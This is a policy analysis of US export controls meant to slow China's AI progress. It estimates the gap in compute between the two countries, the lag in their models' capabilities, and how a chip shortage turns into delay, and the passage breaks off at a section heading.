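# Slowing China's AI Development as a US Strategy: Export Restrictions, Partnerships and Their Limits

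## The strategy and the supply chain it acts on

Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's development of artificial intelligence, mainly by restricting its access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a government license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The United States also pursues partnerships. It presses the allied countries that make chips and chipmaking tools to adopt matching rules, and it promotes American AI technology in most of the rest of the world. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the two policies as a pair, with controls shrinking China's supply of computing power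 while partnerships and domestic industrial policy enlarge America's.

Computing power, or compute, is used both to train AI models and to run them. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its performance. The model is trained first on trillions of fragments of raw text and other data, then on millions of selected examples, and then on practice problems with known solutions. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, requires a huge number of chips at once. CSIS puts the number for OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023, at about 25,000 and cites estimates that a single model could need millions by 2030. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task. The compute needed for inference grows with the number of users and the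 length of their tasks, so a country short of chips may train a good model and still be unable to serve it to everyone who wants it.

AI also needs electricity, data and skilled people, and China is strong in all three. *The Weakest Link*, a survey of AI inputs by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts China's electricity consumption at around double America's. It puts China's expected output of science and engineering doctorates in 2025 at 77,000, compared with roughly 40,000 in the United States. Chips are the exception. American policy concentrates on them because China needs them in large numbers and the best ones come from foreign suppliers.

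### What it means to slow a rival

The usual measure of the US lead is the number of months between an American model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put it at six to nine months. A restriction can delay China once, after which it advances at its old pace, or it can slow that pace, so that the lead keeps growing for as long as the restriction lasts. A country that advances at nine-tenths of its rival's speed falls about another month behind every ten months.

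"Slowing China" covers three aims that need different policies. The first is to stop China's developers from ever reaching some level of capability. Few defenders of the controls promise this. CSIS explicitly rejects a perfect embargo as a goal and argues for raising the scale of the competition until a mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips no longer suffices. The second, more modest aim is to hold China a fixed distance behind. Under this policy, the United States withholds its newest chips, sells older ones, and raises the limit on what it sells as its own technology improves. The third aim is to widen the lead by keeping that limit fixed, so that the gap between what Americans can use and what China can buy grows with every new generation of chips.

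For a long time, the official aim was to keep a fixed lead. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in a speech on September 16, 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which America needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the measures America and its allies had just taken against Russia showed that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as block sales. Sweeping restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking tools followed the next month. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), traces them to a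 conclusion inside the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

A critical essay, Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, calls this policy the "Sullivan Doctrine". "As large as possible" is a weak goal because it sets no end point, so nobody can say when the policy has succeeded. Washington has also not kept to it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the generation before the company's best. This was a step back toward the sliding scale, and Brookings reports that Sullivan called it "nuts". Congress was meanwhile moving to restrict China's use of rented chips, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the combination left America's purpose unclear. In April 2026 John Moolenaar,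 who chairs the House Select Committee on China, still wanted a "decisive lead", according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. His committee published its own investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), on the same day.

Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, which he counted in generations. That lead does not necessarily produce a lead in AI models, which is counted in months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centers as their Chinese counterparts in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Over the same period, Chinese developers narrowed the gap between the two countries' models.

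### From chip design to AI model

The chain of suppliers behind an AI model starts with a company that designs chips. Nvidia, in California, leads the field, and its main Chinese rival is Huawei. David Feith, who favors strict controls, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Chinese designers have still increased their share of China's AI chip market, which reached nearly 41% in 2025, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to the House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. Most Chinese AI companies still write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Chinese designers still depend on Western design software, chiefly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, according to the House Select Committee on China.

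Nvidia and most other chip designers own no factories. They send their finished designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. Nvidia uses TSMC, in Taiwan. Huawei lost access to TSMC under American rules in 2020 and relies on SMIC, China's largest foundry. The industry grades production processes in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area and more computing per watt. SMIC's most advanced large-scale process is at 7 nanometers, while TSMC is moving most of its advanced capacity to 2. By Rhodium Group's count, TSMC also has more than eleven times as much capacity in processes finer than 7 nanometers as Huawei and SMIC have at 7.

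How much SMIC can make is in dispute, but the evidence suggests that China makes advanced chips in volume, using an older process than TSMC and producing far fewer. The House Select Committee on China wrote that SMIC had yet to produce advanced logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, at production volume. But according to Chan, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 units of its newest AI chip in 2026, and Rhodium Group estimated that even poor yields would allow processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027.

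SMIC's main constraint is machinery, above all lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and China still has none in commercial use. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so its engineers split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them on top of each other. Each extra exposure adds a chance of error, so fewer chips on each silicon wafer work and each working chip costs more.

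A foundry needs many other machines, for etching, depositing and inspecting thin layers of material. The big suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which are American, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China, and foreign firms still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market. The suppliers keep some influence after the sale because the machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers.

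AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Without it, the processor would be idle much of the time for lack of data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have roughly 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. China hopes to get HBM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which aimed to begin mass production of an older type in 2026. Memory may limit China's output of AI chips more than processor production does. Rhodium Group argues that even if SMIC meets the most optimistic forecasts for processors, the supply of Chinese HBM will limit how many finished AI chips Huawei can sell.

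The finished chips go into data centers, where operators wire tens of thousands of them together and supply power and cooling. American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business, and Alibaba and Tencent are among the large Chinese operators. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 to match America's total compute, even with chips that use far more energy for the same work. Operators can rent out their chips over the internet, so the customer and the hardware may be in different countries.

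AI developers are at the end of the chain. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. China comes closest to the United States at this stage. In 2025 it released 31 notable models, compared with 45 from the United States and fewer than ten from any other country. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models.

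A step in the supply chain becomes a pressure point when very few firms can carry it out and a newcomer would need years to learn how. EUV lithography has only one supplier, and HBM has three. Most of the pressure points are outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Washington can restrict some foreign sales by law, because its rules can cover goods made abroad with American technology. For the rest, it has to persuade other governments, and Sullivan made alliances one of the four pillars of his technology strategy. China has its own pressure points at the start of the chain. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in Rhodium Group's survey, and it produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fiber-optic cables that data centers need.

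### Five things to withhold

The United States can withhold five things from China: chips, chipmaking tools, remote use of chips, the outputs of AI models, and people.

Withholding chips works fastest, because a developer runs short as soon as it needs more. It takes longer to slow a developer by withholding chipmaking tools, but the effect is greater because each machine would have helped make chips for many years.

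Remote use became an issue because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia about as well as one nearby. The House Select Committee on China cites reports that the Chinese technology company ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia, at a time when the controls covered where chips were shipped but not who used them. The US government sought to change this in mid-November 2026 with a new rule that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Didi Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users.

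Model outputs are the answers, code and reasoning that a model produces. A rival can collect them in bulk and use them to train a weaker model, a method known as distillation. AI companies themselves are the first line of defense against distillation, since they decide who gets an account and can look for suspicious patterns of use.

The United States can restrict China's access to AI expertise in two opposite ways. It can keep Chinese researchers out of its laboratories, so that they take no knowledge home, or it can hire as many as possible, so that they do not work for Chinese developers. Sullivan leaned toward hiring, calling the ability to attract the world's best technical talent an advantage "that's ours to lose". Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly because there are more chips to work with.

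### Four tests

Whether the strategy is realistic comes down to four questions:

1. Do the restrictions bite? They have to leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, and the shortage has to delay their models.
2. Do they hold? Chips and tools may still reach China through legal gaps, through allies that decline to follow, or through diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a forbidden buyer by way of a permitted one.
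3. Do they backfire? Restrictions may push China to build its own chip industry sooner, or provoke retaliation that costs the United States more than it gains.
4. Is the time gained worth having? A few months matter only if the United States can do something valuable with them.

The same control can do well on one test and badly on another. The ban on EUV machines has held since 2019, so China cannot make 5-nanometer chips at scale. Yet Chan counts the ban among the measures that drove Beijing to seek self-sufficiency in chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has since built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Much of the public debate overlooks such mixed results. CSIS complains that analysts, lacking agreed measures of success, rely on whatever is easy to count, and that the controls are "alternately hailed one moment and vilified the next".

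Supporters of tighter controls include the House committee, Feith and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers. In the middle, Chan would keep selective controls but put most of the effort into American AI, while Fedasiuk's *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026) proposes selling American compute to everyone except China. Among the skeptics, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail. In February 2026, Brookings argued for loosening them on the premise that AI progress had plateaued, but the models released since then have disproved that premise.

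## How much computing power each country has

The leading US AI developers have roughly ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, according to projections for the end of 2026 by the researchers Pilz and Khan in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026). They estimate that the top five US developers average 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese developers 130,000. A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia B300 chip, and analysts use the unit to add up chips of different strength. Pilz and Khan give 80% odds that the true ratio is between 6 and 18.

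Other estimates are similar. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other. On Pilz and Khan's numbers, even if the top five Chinese developers pooled their compute, they would have 650,000 B300-equivalents, less than half as much as the average top American developer.

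### Why the ratio depends on the question

Pilz and Khan get a ratio of about 11 when they count chips by location and 8.1 when they count them by user. The second figure is lower because Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries. The count by user is a better guide to the models Chinese developers can build now, while the count by location better shows how much computing power they would have left if foreign data centers stopped serving them.

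The ratio also depends on which aspect of chip performance is measured. Analysts usually use H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. But as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out, performance also depends on memory bandwidth, the maximum speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is running, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text.

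China's chips compare better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic power. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Measured by arithmetic power, they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, even though the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Measured by memory bandwidth, Pilz and Khan's ratio for the top five developers falls to 6.2. Chinese developers are therefore still very short of capacity for serving users, but less so than the headline ratio suggests.

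### Counting another country's chips

Nobody publishes a full list of the AI chips that Chinese companies own or rent. ChinaTalk tried to count them by adding up the compute China gets through every channel.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
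| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The count of Chinese-made chips rests largely on company reports and sales estimates. ChinaTalk estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips with a simulation, which drew values from a likely range for each unknown quantity many thousands of times and took the middle of the resulting totals. A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the error bars are so wide.

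By this count, China had about a seventh of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Pilz and Khan's projection, converted at about 2.5 H100s per B300, gives the average top American developer about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than ChinaTalk found in China and its rented data centers combined.

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of the ChinaTalk study pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) This figure allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's estimate. If it refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's first three channels. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

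The smuggling estimate is uncertain. ChinaTalk's simulation first put the 2025 figure at 240,000 H100-equivalents, then raised it to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The true number may be much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. With the newest chips, that much power could run around 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Older chips need more power for the same work, so the total would be smaller, but probably still well above ChinaTalk's central estimate.

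Rented chips are hard to count because neither side has much reason to publicize the deal. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one deal that came out through company filings. The British data center company Nscale had rented the chips, which are in Norway, to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

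Even a perfect count of chips would not show how much computing they do. Some have burned out. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them may be hard to keep running. Outsiders also have few independent tests of whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speeds. Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using chips rented abroad for large training runs, because chips exchange data during training mainly with others in the same building. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay, as a ChinaTalk reader argued.

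### Inside one Chinese data center

Satellite images of individual data centers can be used to check these estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research organization Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building's roof show roughly how much computing equipment it can hold. One of the campus's three zones had so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye ruled it out as a site for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

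Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapor hung over a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the fans indicated that they were spinning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. They inferred which chips were inside by matching each building's opening date with Huawei's sales about four months earlier. They concluded that Horinger had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

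The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei's Horinger data center in China has 7% of that, or 13% at the top of its estimated range. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the American site will reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

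Horinger is a fair example of a big Chinese data center. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI finds that a data center of Horinger's present size would have been the world's largest in August 2024, and that the size of the largest has since doubled every seven months. By this measure, China is about two years behind in data center size, much longer than the six to nine months Wang estimates for its models.

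One site isn't enough to determine the national ratio. The 14-fold gap between the two campuses is within Pilz and Khan's range, but one campus is the largest American project and the other is a typical large Chinese one. China may also spread its chips over more sites. Horinger has only about 3% of the compute in ChinaTalk's total.

### What Chinese developers say about shortage

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. Feith told Congress that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint on their ambitions. The Shanghai developer MiniMax released its M4 model on December 3, 2026, and subtitled the announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". Three days later its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the model at 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint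 in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

*MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (Liu, 2026), a fuller report of the same event, describes compute as one of several shortages. When MiniMax began designing M4 a year earlier, Yan said, it also lacked a good enough model architecture, enough high-quality data and a large-scale system for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Yan said Chinese models had improved more slowly than foreign ones because the basic models were too small and the reinforcement learning was not as good. More chips would help with both problems, but neither depends on chips alone. MiniMax had devoted only 20% of its compute to reinforcement learning and plans to raise that to 50% for its next model.

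According to Liu's report, MiniMax used on the order of ten thousand chips for 30 or 40 training runs and experiments at once during the last two months of work on M4. Yan said MiniMax may already be one of the largest operators of computing power in China. By comparison, Colossus 2, which three companies, including Anthropic, share, has the equivalent of more than 400,000 B300s.

Founders have reasons to talk about a chip shortage. MiniMax's share price was 88% below its peak for the year, and a lack of chips is easier to admit than bad decisions. Huawei's behavior is stronger evidence of a shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home. The delay meant giving up sales that would have won it foreign customers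 at Nvidia's expense.

### Electricity and state money

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast construction program that includes floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-story building. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain new data centers in the United States. To power Colossus 2 quickly, its owner installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

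So far, though, the United States leads in data center energy capacity, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, even if China looks better placed to expand. China also needs more electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger in China uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2 in the United States. Cheap and plentiful power can make up for that inefficiency, but only once China has the chips to use it. About a quarter of the server racks in the Horinger area are empty, which suggests that China can build data centers and power lines faster than it can supply them with chips.

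The same problem limits what the Chinese state can achieve by spending on data centers. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. The best-known state program moves computing to western regions, where land and power are cheap. It had received $6.1 billion in public money by August 2024, and about $28 billion including private investment, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* by Introl, a data center contractor. These figures are rough and leave out other state support, such as local subsidies. But Chinese public spending would have to be many times larger than the known figures to come near the $670 billion or so, around 2% of US GDP, that Carnegie expects America's largest technology companies to spend on computing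 clusters in 2026.

### Export controls or a lack of capital?

The two countries differ most in private investment, which complicates the case for export controls. Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese developers to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend twelve times that in one year. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what Colossus 2 cost, Alibaba's three-year budget would buy about one and a half data centers of that size. Smaller developers have much less capital. MiniMax's total market value was about $7 billion at its early December share price, a fifth of the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

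Rhodium Group found a tenfold gap in data center spending between the US and China for 2025, which is about the same as the gap in computing power. Export controls hold down Chinese spending, so the similar ratios don't show that money alone explains the gap in computing power. Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that suppliers aren't allowed to sell them, and developers that can't serve more customers earn less to invest in their next models.

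For now, Chinese companies are limited more by the supply of chips than by money, and the export controls are a large part of the reason. Huawei's customers want more chips than it can make. If they were mainly short of money, Huawei would have chips left over to export. ByteDance goes as far as Norway to rent Nvidia chips. Price does not seem to be the main problem either, since Epoch AI found that Chinese chips had historically offered similar value for money but were available only in smaller quantities.

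If the controls were lifted, Chinese companies would be limited more by capital than by the supply of chips. They would buy more chips and probably raise their budgets, and the tenfold American lead in computing power would shrink. They would not catch up quickly, because American developers earn far more revenue and can use it to raise or borrow more money. The controls therefore account for some of the American lead, but how much depends on how far Chinese investment would rise without them, and none of these estimates is enough to determine that.

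## How a shortage of computing power delays AI models

Since 2023, Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and nine months. By simple arithmetic on growth rates, a tenfold shortage of compute should cause a longer delay, of 11 to 18 months. Chinese developers have evidently made up for part of the shortage, and how they did it affects how much delay further restrictions could add.

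### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines models' results on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure China's lag on each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Through December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

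Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. In Epoch AI's scores for 2026, the lag was about seven months in mid-July, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model. It fell to a little over four months on July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. No Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by September 1, so the lag was back to almost six months. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on the date chosen, and China looks closest on the day a new Chinese model comes out.

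The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro's estimated ability was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

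Epoch AI's scores also put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, but its rule gives a lag of only five months for the same week. This is partly because CAISI counted from the release of GPT-5, while Epoch AI counts from the day a clearly better American model replaced it, and partly because Epoch AI ranks a different Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, above V4 Pro. The two estimates therefore disagree much less about the models than the gap between their figures implies.

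Some comparisons rely on users' votes instead of tasks with right answers. The evaluator Arena shows people two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better and turns the votes into ratings. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models' user ratings in March 2026. The percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If the top model had a typical rating of around 1,500, 2.7% would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. There is no simple formula for converting that preference into the number of months by which Chinese models lag.

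Dan Wang's November 2026 estimate of six to nine months fits CAISI's figure and is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's for the summer.

### Why the choice of test matters

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while they completed 28.5. The assessment also tested the models on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on 20 of them,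 and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Even broad averages give different estimates of the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, where Chinese developers have concentrated their efforts. The ECI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

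Developers tend to report results that favor their own models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics contests, scoring 96% or 97% on each. But it scored 44% on CAISI's unpublished programming test, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on a largely secret test of abstract reasoning, against 79%. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests deserve more weight.

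All these figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score is five points wide. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so five points is more than four months of progress, about as long as the lag itself. The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI finds that in early 2026 open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by four months if a plausible tie is enough, and by six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

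Half a year is a fair estimate of how far Chinese models lag on broad tests in 2026. The lag is longer in hacking and on unfamiliar problems, and there may be none in web design.

### Models that developers hold back

Comparing release dates probably understates the American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but Anthropic did not launch it until April 7. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version of Mythos Preview, followed on June 9. Chinese developers also test models before releasing them, but American companies' delays are probably longer because they do more safety testing and have held back models with strong hacking abilities.

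China's lag behind the United States can be measured backward, as the time since American developers reached China's present level, or forward, as the time China will need to reach America's present level. Mythos Preview hardly affects the backward-looking lag, because weaker American models had already passed Kimi K3's level, but a strong unreleased model makes a big difference to the forward-looking lag. By extending the trends in both countries' scores, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This forecast depends on the trends continuing, but the forward-looking lag matters most to a government worried about a particular capability, because it estimates how long the government has before China gets that capability.

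### What compute alone would predict

A simple model shows how a shortage of compute turns into a delay. Suppose an AI model's capability depends only on effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose also that the leading country has R times as much compute as the follower, and that each year the leader's compute grows by a factor of c and the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of a.

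First, assume that both countries share every improvement in algorithms at once. The follower then has 1/R of the leader's effective compute. Call the lag T, in years. Over that time the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of (c × a)^T, and this factor must equal R. Taking logarithms gives:

T = ln R / ln(c × a)

Now assume instead that the follower's algorithms are as far behind as its models. It uses the same algorithms today that the leader used T years ago, so better algorithms do nothing to close the gap. The growth of compute alone has to make up the factor of R:

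T = ln R / ln c

The average top American developer has about ten times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so R = 10. If each year compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the lag is 2.30 / 2.60 = 0.88 years (about 11 months) when both countries share algorithms, and 2.30 / 1.50 = 1.53 years (about 18 months) when they do not. The table shows the lag at both ends of Pilz and Khan's range for the compute ratio.

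| Compute ratio (R) | Lag with shared algorithms | Lag with delayed algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 18 months |
| 18 | 13 months | 23 months |

The results are sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If compute only triples each year, the two lags for R = 10 rise to 13 and 25 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lag with shared algorithms falls to seven months. Faster progress shortens the lag even when the ratio of compute stays the same, because the leader reached the follower's current level more recently.

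Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, about three months with shared algorithms and five and a half without. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 therefore adds as much lag as raising it from one to two, and either step requires halving the rival's compute or doubling America's own. A constant ratio produces a constant lag, so if the United States wants its lead to keep growing, as Sullivan's 2022 speech implied, it has to increase the ratio every year.

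### Why the actual lag is shorter

Under the same assumptions, with shared algorithms, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 4.6. Chinese models have performed as if their developers had more than twice the compute they have.

Part of the explanation is that following takes less computing power than leading. A follower can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments because it often learns what worked from a published paper or just from seeing a new product. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own, R1, which scored higher on the ECI than either of OpenAI's. By Epoch AI's estimate, training R1 took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-4 had two years earlier. The first formula assumes that a follower learns of improvements at once, but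 it doesn't account for the compute saved by skipping failed experiments.

Chinese developers also benefit from distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that this could undercut the chip controls.

A country with few chips can also concentrate them on training. American developers use much of their compute to serve customers, so the ratio may be smaller for training than for total compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates give this some support. They put training at 66 trillion trillion operations for GPT-5 and 15 trillion trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which came out a month later. That ratio is 4.4, well below ten. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than Qwen3-Max with only 4.2 trillion trillion operations, about a sixteenth of GPT-5's total. Alibaba may have narrowed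 the gap by concentrating its chips, but Moonshot must have relied on something else.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that Chinese engineers, forced to economize, now get more out of each chip than Americans do. A comparison with a small American model supports this view. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the first Kimi K2 came out less than a month apart in 2025, with nearly identical ECI scores. OpenAI's model took about 4.9 trillion trillion operations to train and Moonshot's took about 3.0 trillion trillion, a modest difference given how rough these estimates are. Small models have become efficient in both countries, but American developers mostly put their effort into bigger ones.

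Finally, part of the shortfall is an artifact of the tests. If the private benchmarks are right and the lag in spring 2026 was nearer eight months than five, the prediction of 11 months with shared algorithms is fairly close. The prediction of 18 months fits badly with every estimate, so algorithms evidently reach China much faster than chips do.

### What a developer gives up when chips are short

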